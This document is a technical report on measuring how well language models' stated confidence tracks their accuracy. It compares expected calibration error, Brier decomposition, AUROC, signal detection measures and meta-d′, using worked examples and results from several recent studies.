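# Measuring the reliability of language models' stated confidence with paired comparisons and signal detection

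## What calibration error measures and what it misses

Verbal confidence is a language model's own statement, in a number or in words, of how sure it is that an answer is right. People ask language models about medicine, law, code and much else, and the answers read equally well whether they are right or wrong. A user deciding which answers to trust and which to check can ask the model how sure it is, and the reply might be "90%" or "fairly confident". Researchers have mostly measured the reliability of such replies with one figure, the expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the share of answers that turn out right. Two older families of methods measure properties that this figure misses. Paired comparison comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and signal detection comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what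 observers perceive.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can get a model to state its confidence by adding a line or two to the prompt. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each question, they asked for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a blind guess. They scored a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random answer at 25%, because leaving these replies out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. Other researchers ask models to express confidence with a label from a short list or an ordinary phrase.

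How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on when the model is asked. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence before solving math problems, that confidence did not distinguish the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong. Confidence stated after solving them distinguished the two fairly well. The AUROC (the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half) rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.79.

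Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns, at each step, to every token that could come next, so the model does not have to state its confidence. A researcher with access to these probabilities can average them over the tokens of the answer or, in a multiple-choice test, use the probabilities of the four answer letters. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a variant for open questions called P(true). The model answers, a second prompt asks whether that answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of "true" as against "false". None of these methods measures only how likely the answer is to be right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes token probability as a measure of fluency, which depends on the model's habits of phrasing as well as on the quality of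 the answer.

A researcher can also ignore both the statement and the probabilities, ask the same question several times with some randomness in the generation, and take the agreement among the answers as the confidence. Ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds another family of methods, classifiers trained on a model's internal activations.

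Verbal confidence is popular largely because it is convenient. Commercial services often withhold token probabilities, but a model can give a confidence number along with its answer, with almost no extra computation. Verbal confidence is also the only one of these signals that an ordinary user is likely to see.

### Calibration and its error

A model has good calibration when its stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that are right at that level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level, so that the probability of being right, given a stated confidence of p, is p. No finite test can check every value of p. Guo and colleagues therefore used an approximation that Naeini and others had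 proposed in 2015, the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers by confidence into bins of equal width, often ten or fifteen of them, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the share of those that are right, and cₖ their mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its stated confidence levels fall into four of ten bins.

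| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. The model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in all the others. These errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

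The table also shows some discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Answers in the top bin are right more often than answers in the bottom one. The ECE does not reflect this because it uses only the size of each bin's gap and the number of answers in that bin. Steyvers and Peters distinguish metacognitive calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, as does a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), *Metacognition in LLMs*. *CALIBER* (2026) calls these "absolute calibration" and "failure prediction".

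### Two models

Cacioli uses two imaginary models to show that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. Model A always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its ECE is zero. Model B gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and it is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.8 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.60| = 0.16.

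Judged by calibration error, Model A is perfect and Model B is rather poor. But someone with time to check only 20 of each model's 100 answers would catch all of Model B's errors by checking the 20 answers marked 60%. With Model A, they could do no better than choose answers at random, which would catch two of the ten errors on average. Someone who reads "90%" next to a drug dose from Model A learns how often the model is right in general, but nothing specific to that dose.

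Even if both models were right 90% of the time, Model B would have a worse ECE than Model A, at 0.105 compared with zero. Model B is an exaggerated example, since real confidence levels for right and wrong answers overlap. Model A is more realistic. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale along with the right ones.

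If a model always states the same confidence, its ECE is the distance between that number and its accuracy. The ECE can therefore go from good to terrible when the questions change, even if the model's stated confidence stays the same. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports an example. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text, named the food in 100 photographs under 19 conditions, which included clean, blurred, compressed and darkened images. Its mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout. Under most conditions its accuracy was close to that range, so the ECE was low. In the darkest photographs its accuracy fell to 0.22 while its mean stated confidence was still 0.87, and the ECE rose to 0.65.

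Under the easier conditions, the low ECE hid a large difference between verbal and token confidence. When Ferdous shrank the photographs heavily and enlarged them again, the model got 92 of 100 right. On those answers, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and token confidence had an AUROC of 0.95. Eight errors are not many, but the confidence intervals for the two AUROCs do not overlap. Ferdous bases this point on the clean images instead, but the model made only one mistake there, which is very little evidence for estimating an AUROC. In the darkest photographs, token confidence did no better than verbal confidence.

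### The Brier score and Murphy's split

Weather forecasters ran into this problem long before anyone had a language model to question. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed to score a forecast by its squared distance from what happened. Applied to answers, in the form now common, the score is

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Brier's own version also counted the squared error on "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice today's values. The score is a "proper" one, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they really believe.

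Brier's example had ten forecasts and three days of rain. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, where lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are".

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, made the difficulty precise by splitting the score into three terms. If the answers form groups by stated confidence, and ā is the overall share of right answers, then

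Brier = REL − RES + UNC

REL = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (cₖ − aₖ)²

RES = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − ā)²

UNC = ā(1 − ā)

REL (reliability) is similar to the ECE but uses squares instead of absolute values. Despite its name, it measures error, so zero is best. RES (resolution) is large when accuracy varies a lot between confidence levels. UNC (uncertainty) depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

Model A has one group, whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy, and both REL and RES are zero. For Model B, REL is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.074, and RES is 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.160.

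| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.160 |
| Reliability term (lower is better) | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.074 |

Model B now comes out slightly ahead, but the narrow margin is misleading. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains REL and RES by replacing each stated value with the share of answers that were right at that value. REL is how much this recalibration improves the Brier score, and RES is how much the recalibrated values beat a constant forecast of the average. Recalibrating Model B turns its 95% into 100% and its 60% into 0%, which brings its score to a perfect zero. Model A stays at 0.090 because it is already calibrated. The forecasters Zhu and Ebert note that, in principle, statistical correction can always repair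 reliability in Murphy's sense but can never improve resolution.

A correction that reduces calibration error on one sample can increase it on another. Ferdous rescaled Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with a correction fitted on clean images, and the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images fell from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest images it rose from 0.650 to 0.756, because the stated confidence was nearly constant and the correction raised it regardless of the image.

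ECE and resolution can also rank real signals in opposite orders. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared recalibrated verbal confidence with agreement among sampled answers in Qwen models. The verbal confidence had about half the ECE but also half the resolution.

The Brier score is harder to interpret for language models than for weather forecasts. Forecasters don't affect how often it rains, so the uncertainty term, UNC, is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days. A language model is predicting its own success, so UNC changes with its accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but Model B shows that this doesn't always follow. Some of their results still support firm conclusions. Their baseline is a guesser who says 25% every time and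 is right 25% of the time, which gives a score of 0.1875, all of it from UNC. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and since UNC cannot exceed 0.25, at least 0.117 of this must be miscalibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions and scored 0.103. Saying 82.7% every time would have given it a score of 0.143, so its confidence must carry some information about individual answers, though the score alone doesn't show how much.

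ECE also depends on how answers are binned. With two wide bins instead of ten, both of Model B's confidence levels fall into the upper bin, where mean confidence is 0.88 and accuracy is 0.80, so its ECE halves to 0.08. Siegert notes that binning also keeps Murphy's terms from adding up exactly to the Brier score when the values within a bin differ.

A proper score is therefore a better target than the ECE, but training on it does not guarantee discrimination. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness (the Brier score for a single answer). The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the fact that such training adjusts only the confidence values the model states. The update for each value is proportional to the probability that the model states it, so a model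 that almost never says 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be better. Instead, it shifts its stated confidence among a few high values until the average roughly matches its accuracy, and ends up closer to Model A.

### Four separate questions

In Murphy's work, as in meteorology generally, "reliability" means calibration, and the "reliability diagram", which plots accuracy against confidence, takes its name from this sense. From here on, this report uses the word in its psychometric sense, which is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or asks in an equivalent way. Validity is how far a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Model A is much like a bathroom scale that always shows 70 kilograms, which is perfectly reliable but has no validity.

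A stated confidence can be assessed on whether it is repeatable, whether it discriminates between right and wrong answers, and whether its level is right. Asking again, rewording the question and changing the response scale all test repeatability. Paired comparison adds another test by asking the model which of two answers it is more sure of, over many pairs, and checking whether its choices fit a single ranking. AUROC measures discrimination, and signal detection tries to separate discrimination from the difficulty of the task. The ECE and Murphy's first term are suited to assessing the level, which is the easiest of these properties to fix after the fact.

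No score that compares confidence with correctness can show whether a model's stated confidence reflects what it knows. A model might discriminate fairly well between its right and wrong answers by stating lower confidence whenever a question looks hard, without drawing on anything specific to its own answer. Evidence has to come partly from inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry a usable signal of their own accuracy along one direction in their internal activations, and that verbal confidence lies along another, almost at right angles to it. This does not prove that the stated confidence ignores the internal signal, but it is a reason not to assume that it is a readout of that signal.

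## How well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Signal detection theory describes decisions based on noisy evidence. In a typical experiment, a listener hears bursts of static, half of which hide a faint tone, and says after each one whether the tone was there. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that the theory applies whenever someone must tell two kinds of stimuli apart. We can treat a model's right and wrong answers as the two kinds, and its stated confidence as the evidence.

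### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory assumes that each burst of static gives the listener some amount of evidence for a tone, and that this amount varies even when the sound does not. Over many trials, the evidence forms two bell curves, one for static alone and one, centered higher, for static with a tone. The curves overlap, so the listener will inevitably make some mistakes. The listener can choose a criterion, which is the minimum amount of evidence for answering "yes".

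The hit rate, H, is the share of bursts with a tone that get a "yes". The false alarm rate, F, is the share of bursts without a tone that get one. A lower criterion raises both, and someone who says "yes" every time has a perfect hit rate without hearing anything. The theory therefore uses the two rates together. If both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

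c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The value c gives the place of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves, and so measures bias. It is negative for a listener who says "yes" readily.

| Listener | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
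|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

These three listeners hear equally well. They differ only in how much evidence they want before they say so.

### Confidence as a Type 2 judgment

Answering the question is a Type 1 judgment, and judging whether that answer is right is a Type 2 judgment. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, apply signal detection to Type 2 judgments. A Type 2 hit is a right answer given with high confidence, and a Type 2 false alarm is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Type 2 sensitivity is the same as discrimination. Bias is the tendency to state high confidence whether or not the answer is right.

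The formula for d′ requires two normal curves of equal width, so it doesn't suit Type 2 rates, though some psychologists have used it for them. In a task with two possible answers, a mistake happens when the evidence lands on the wrong side of the criterion, usually only just across it. Mistakes are therefore most common at low confidence and become rarer as confidence rises, so they don't follow a normal curve. Fleming and Lau cite simulations in which Type 2 d′ changed with the observer's overall level of confidence, although it was meant to remove that influence. They find the same fault in ordinary correlations between confidence and correctness.

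Another method is to try every threshold in turn, which doesn't require bell curves. Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its six right answers have confidence 95, 95, 95, 95, 90 and 90, and its four wrong ones have 95, 95, 90 and 80. Each of the three stated values, 80, 90 and 95, can be the threshold between high and low confidence.

| Counts as high confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
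|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90 and above | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 80 and above | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis gives four points, which are joined to form the Type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the points would lie near the diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 below it. Perfect discrimination would take the curve through the top left corner and give an area of 1. Here the three strips under the curve have areas of 0.167, 0.208 and 0.250, which add up to an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.625.

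### AUROC as a paired comparison

The same figure comes out of a procedure with no curve in it. Match every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs, and see which member of each pair has the higher confidence. The right answer wins 10 pairs and loses 4, and the other 10 are ties. *B-CARE* (2026), on ranking the errors of automatic classifiers, writes the rule in this form:

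AUROC = (wins + ½ · ties) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

This gives (10 + 5)/24 = 15/24 = 0.625 again. It has long been known that the random-pair definition of AUROC agrees with the area under the curve. Hanley and McNeil showed this for medical imaging ratings of diseased and healthy patients in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, and identified the area with the standard Wilcoxon rank statistic. The model gives its confidence numbers one at a time without comparing them, and the researcher pairs them afterwards.

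Ten of the 24 pairs are ties, which is a lot, and they add five points to the score because each tie counts as half a point. If a finer confidence scale put the right answer ahead in every tied pair, the AUROC would be 20/24, or 0.833. If it put the wrong answer ahead in all of them, the AUROC would be 10/24, or 0.417, which is worse than chance. We can't tell from the stated confidences where in that range the AUROC would fall.

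*B-CARE* scores how likely a classification is to be wrong using ratings between 0 and 3, and the score can take only seven values. On 800 examples about COVID, a rival score took about 790 values and ranked the errors better. *B-CARE* attributes a substantial part of the gap to ties in its own score. Using the rival score only to break those ties raised the AUROC of *B-CARE*'s score to between 0.77 and 0.79.

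A small sample also makes the AUROC sensitive to single answers. The 24 pairs come from only ten answers, so one answer affects many pairs. If the model's stated confidence in its last wrong answer had been 95 instead of 80, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.625 to 0.458.

### From AUROC to d′

The idea of a random pair also links AUROC to d′. Suppose that the evidence behind right answers does follow a normal curve with mean d′ and standard deviation 1, and the evidence behind wrong answers one with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. Draw one value from each and subtract the wrong from the right. The difference is again normal. Its mean is d′, and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The right answer wins whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

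AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the reverse of z. (L. L. Thurstone's model of paired comparison uses the same subtraction.) An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.19. Steyvers and Peters give an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, which would make d′ about 1.08.

The conversion fails if one curve is wider than the other. Suppose the curve for right answers has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25, and the curve for wrong answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then z(H) − z(F) is 1.3 with the threshold at 0.5 and 1.5 with the threshold at 1.5, even though the curves are the same.

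Plotting z(H) against z(F), instead of H against F, makes the problem visible. For normal curves, this z-ROC is a straight line:

z(H) = a + s · z(F)

The slope s is the standard deviation of the wrong answers divided by that of the right ones. A slope of 1 means equal widths, and a slope below 1 means that the evidence behind right answers varies more. The intercept a is the distance between the means in standard deviations of the right answers. A fairer measure divides that distance by a kind of average of the two widths:

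d_a = a · √(2/(1 + s²))

In the example, s is 0.8, a is 1.2 and d_a is about 1.33, whatever the threshold. The formula for AUROC holds again when d_a replaces d′.

When two models have the same AUROC but different slopes, which one is better depends on the threshold. Suppose both have an AUROC of 0.80, but one has a slope of 0.78 and the other has a slope of 1.18. If a hospital sets a threshold that lets through only 5% of wrong answers, it keeps 41% of the right answers from the lower-slope model and 26% from the higher-slope model. If it instead sets a threshold that holds back at most 5% of right answers, it catches 23% of the lower-slope model's errors and 39% of the higher-slope model's errors.

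### Slopes measured in language models

Those two slopes come from real models. Cacioli applied the full signal detection analysis to language models in a March 2026 study, and then in a companion study of the same data, last revised in July. Both studies use token confidence averaged over the answer, so their results do not carry over to verbal confidence.

In the March study, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), for a total of 168,000 trials. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the Llama-3-8B base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. Cacioli preregistered the question of whether raising the temperature acts like a change of criterion, as changing the rewards does with human observers.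 It does not, because temperature changes the answer as well as the confidence. The base model's AUROC rose from 0.75 at the lowest temperature to 0.86 at the highest, while its accuracy fell.

All the slopes in March were below 1, and the study concluded that the evidence behind right answers varies more than the evidence behind wrong ones. It also concluded that calibration metrics alone could not distinguish models that differed in sensitivity and in criterion. In its clearest example, the two Llama models differed by only 0.055 in d_a but by 0.48 in criterion, and the instruction-tuned version assigned high confidence more readily.

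The July revision undoes some of this. The program that marked the answers looked for a close match with a reference answer, so it often missed right answers inside longer sentences. Human judges found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The March study had assumed that missed matches lowered every model's sensitivity equally. With better marking, Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 43% to 56%.

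| Model (TriviaQA, temperature 1) | Slope, March | Slope, companion study, old marking | Slope, new marking | d_a, new marking | AUROC, new marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | – | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

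Most of the change in the slopes probably comes from how the confidence values were grouped. The March study used bins of equal width, some of them nearly empty, while the companion study used eight groups of equal size. The marking doesn't explain most of the change, because the base model's slope had already moved from 0.78 to 1.18 while the old marking was still in use. The March figures for Mistral are also inconsistent, since a d_a of 1.97 implies an AUROC of about 0.92 but the measured AUROC was 0.71. In the new results, all four pairs of values agree to within 0.01. The earlier finding that right answers always have more variable evidence therefore no longer holds. The slope differs from model to model, and the order of the slopes is the same on Natural Questions.

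The new marking reversed the order of Mistral and Llama-3-Instruct on sensitivity. Under the old marking, the companion study reported a d_a of 1.48 for Mistral and 1.39 for Llama. Under the new marking, Mistral's d_a is 1.12 and Llama's is 1.35. Part of Mistral's higher score under the old marking apparently came from its low confidence in long answers that were right but had been marked wrong. The new marking is still imperfect, since 18% of the answers it marks wrong are right, and that share varies between models by a factor of 2.4.

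The claim about calibration metrics holds mathematically, since a single average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot show both sensitivity and bias. The evidence for it from these particular models is now weaker, because the calibration errors compared also depended on the faulty marking. The two Llama models are still fairly close in sensitivity, though the difference between them has roughly doubled.

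In another experiment in the March study, Cacioli had the models score the reference answers instead of their own. In most conditions, these right answers got lower token confidence than the wrong answers the models had written themselves. Random wrong answers scored far lower still, so token confidence carries some information about whether an answer is true, but whether the answer is in the model's own phrasing can matter more.

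### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) counts this as an advantage when comparing verbal with token confidence, since token scores need not be probabilities of being right. But a model that gives 99% confidence for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one also has a perfect AUROC of 1. Software could use those values to sort the answers without error, but a person who saw a single answer marked 98% would think it was almost certainly right.

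AUROC also gives little indication of how many thresholds a user can choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used only eight different values, and more than half of its statements were exactly 95%. This crowding near the top is called saturation. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7%, because the model used no confidence value that would have allowed a threshold in between.

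The straight segments of the ROC curve hide such jumps. A point partway along a segment corresponds to accepting some of a block of tied answers and rejecting the others, which an operator can do only by choosing among them at random. Merdjanovska and colleagues show that this can change which confidence measure scores higher on a related metric, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. When straight lines joined the points, verbal confidence averaged 0.758 over four datasets and token confidence 0.723. When the curve moved in steps, as it does for a user with a fixed threshold, verbal confidence fell to 0.713, below token confidence. Verbal confidence still had the higher AUROC, at 0.661 to 0.623.

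One remedy is to weight each possible digit by the probability the model gave it, instead of using only the stated number. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct confidence values from eight to at least 630, and reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting only 28.1% of answers. But the average AUROC over the four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The method also needs token probabilities, which some services withhold.

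Eight values is not unusual. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) found between one and thirteen levels of verbal confidence in each of 25 combinations of model and dataset. Recalibration cannot add levels, because it gives every answer with the same stated confidence the same new value. They describe verbal confidence as ranking cases "surprisingly well", but they ranked cases by the probability of a "yes" label, which combines the confidence with the answer. A model can do well on that measure by being accurate, even if its confidence does little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

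Finally, AUROC depends on the difficulty of the task. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that even an ideal judge of its own answers cannot know which of its guesses will turn out right, so AUROC falls as guesses become more common. In his simulations, AUROC rose with task performance even though the quality of self-monitoring stayed fixed.

A model's AUROC can fall on a harder test even if it always distinguishes the answers it knows from its guesses. For example, a model might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, stating high confidence whenever it knows the answer and low confidence whenever it guesses. If it knows 80 answers and guesses the other 20, half of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.94. If it knows only 20 answers on a harder test and guesses the other 80, again half of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.67.

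Lucky guesses are much rarer on open questions, and the pattern need not hold there. In Cacioli's corrected results on TriviaQA, Gemma-2 was the most accurate of the four models but had the lowest AUROC. But on multiple-choice tests, a gap in AUROC between two models may reflect little more than a gap in accuracy. Psychologists devised meta-d′ to separate the quality of confidence ratings from accuracy. It expresses that quality in the same units as d′.

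## Correcting discrimination for the difficulty of the task

A model that guesses whenever it doesn't have the answer gets a lower AUROC on a harder multiple-choice test, even if its confidence is always lower when it guesses. AUROC also falls with difficulty when evidence comes in degrees. In a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion between the two bell curves. When d′ is large, most right answers lie far from the criterion, while the few mistakes lie near it. As d′ shrinks, right and wrong answers get increasingly similar confidence.

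The table gives the AUROC of an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer. The criterion is midway between the curves.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

When d′ is 0, as Fleming and Lau point out, every right answer is due to chance, so nobody could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. An observer with a d′ of 2 can reach an AUROC of at most 0.80 using only the evidence behind its answers. An observer with a d′ of 3 and the same AUROC has left some of that evidence unused.

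The effect is just as visible in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on data from experiments in which people chose between two answers and rated their confidence. AUROC was on average 2.3 standard deviations higher for the easiest stimuli than for the hardest.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Meta-d′ comes from reading the table in the other direction. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a person or model actually gave. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

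M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence has been lost by the time the observer rates its confidence. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise to its confidence but not to its decisions. Its d′ stayed at 2, while its M-ratio fell to about 0.64. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example when someone notices a mistake just after answering.

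To estimate meta-d′, researchers count the ratings separately for each stimulus and each answer. Fleming gives an example with three levels of confidence, where S1 and S2 name both the two kinds of stimulus and the two possible answers.

| Stimulus | S1, rating 3 | S1, rating 2 | S1, rating 1 | S2, rating 1 | S2, rating 2 | S2, rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
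| S2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

d′ is calculated without the ratings. The observer answered S2 to 128 of the 146 S2 stimuli and to 16 of the 186 S1 stimuli. The hit rate is therefore 0.88, the false alarm rate is 0.09, and d′ is about 2.5.

Meta-d′ depends on how the ratings differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 distributed its ratings over the right answers exactly as this observer did. It would give the top rating to three or four of the 34 wrong answers and a rating of 2 or 3 to about 15. This observer gave those ratings to 4 and 16 wrong answers, respectively. It was slightly too confident in its wrong answers, so its meta-d′ is slightly below its d′.

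Software fits all the ratings at once. It tries different values of meta-d′ and of the thresholds between ratings, and calculates how likely each combination makes the observed counts:

L(θ) ∝ Π P_θ(rating | stimulus, answer)ⁿ

The product runs over the twelve cells of the table, n is the count in each cell, and θ stands for meta-d′ and the four thresholds. The criterion between the two answers, relative to d′, stays at its observed value. A maximum likelihood fit picks the values that make L largest. A Bayesian fit starts from a broad distribution of plausible values, updates it with the counts, and gives a best estimate and a range for meta-d′. With fewer than about 200 trials per person in Fleming's simulations, maximum likelihood often found differences that did not exist. The estimates were also worse when d′ was low.

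In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio removed most of the effect of difficulty but overcorrected slightly, falling by 0.18 standard deviations as the task became easier. It was also not very repeatable. When the same people did 400 trials a day on different days, their M-ratios had an intraclass correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. No measure that corrects for difficulty reached 0.5.

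### Three models on two-way tasks

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied meta-d′ to the verbal confidence of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. GPT-5 ran at its medium reasoning setting and DeepSeek with its thinking mode off. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each sentence went into a new conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials on the sentiment task, where d′ was very high, and 10,000 on each of the other two.

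| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
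| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1, so every model left some evidence unused. DeepSeek's M-ratio was about the same on sentiment and the missing word, although its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.57, a drop that on its own would suggest much worse self-monitoring. Neither DeepSeek's M-ratios nor GPT-5's differed significantly across the three tasks, though GPT-5's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Mistral's M-ratio did fall, from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.77 and 0.69 on the other tasks.

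Within a single task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly led to the same conclusions about the models. On the speech task, DeepSeek had the highest d′ but the lowest AUROC and M-ratio, so a higher d′ does not always mean a higher AUROC. The missing-word task was much easier for GPT-5, whose d′ was more than twice that of the other two models and whose AUROC was at least 0.20 higher. Its M-ratio was also higher, but Servajean and Servajean call that difference inconclusive because it might be too small to matter.

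AUROC and M-ratio can also rank conditions in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech task (0.80 versus 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 versus 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair, which differs in both model and task, to illustrate the problem. They attribute the reversal to Mistral's lower d′.

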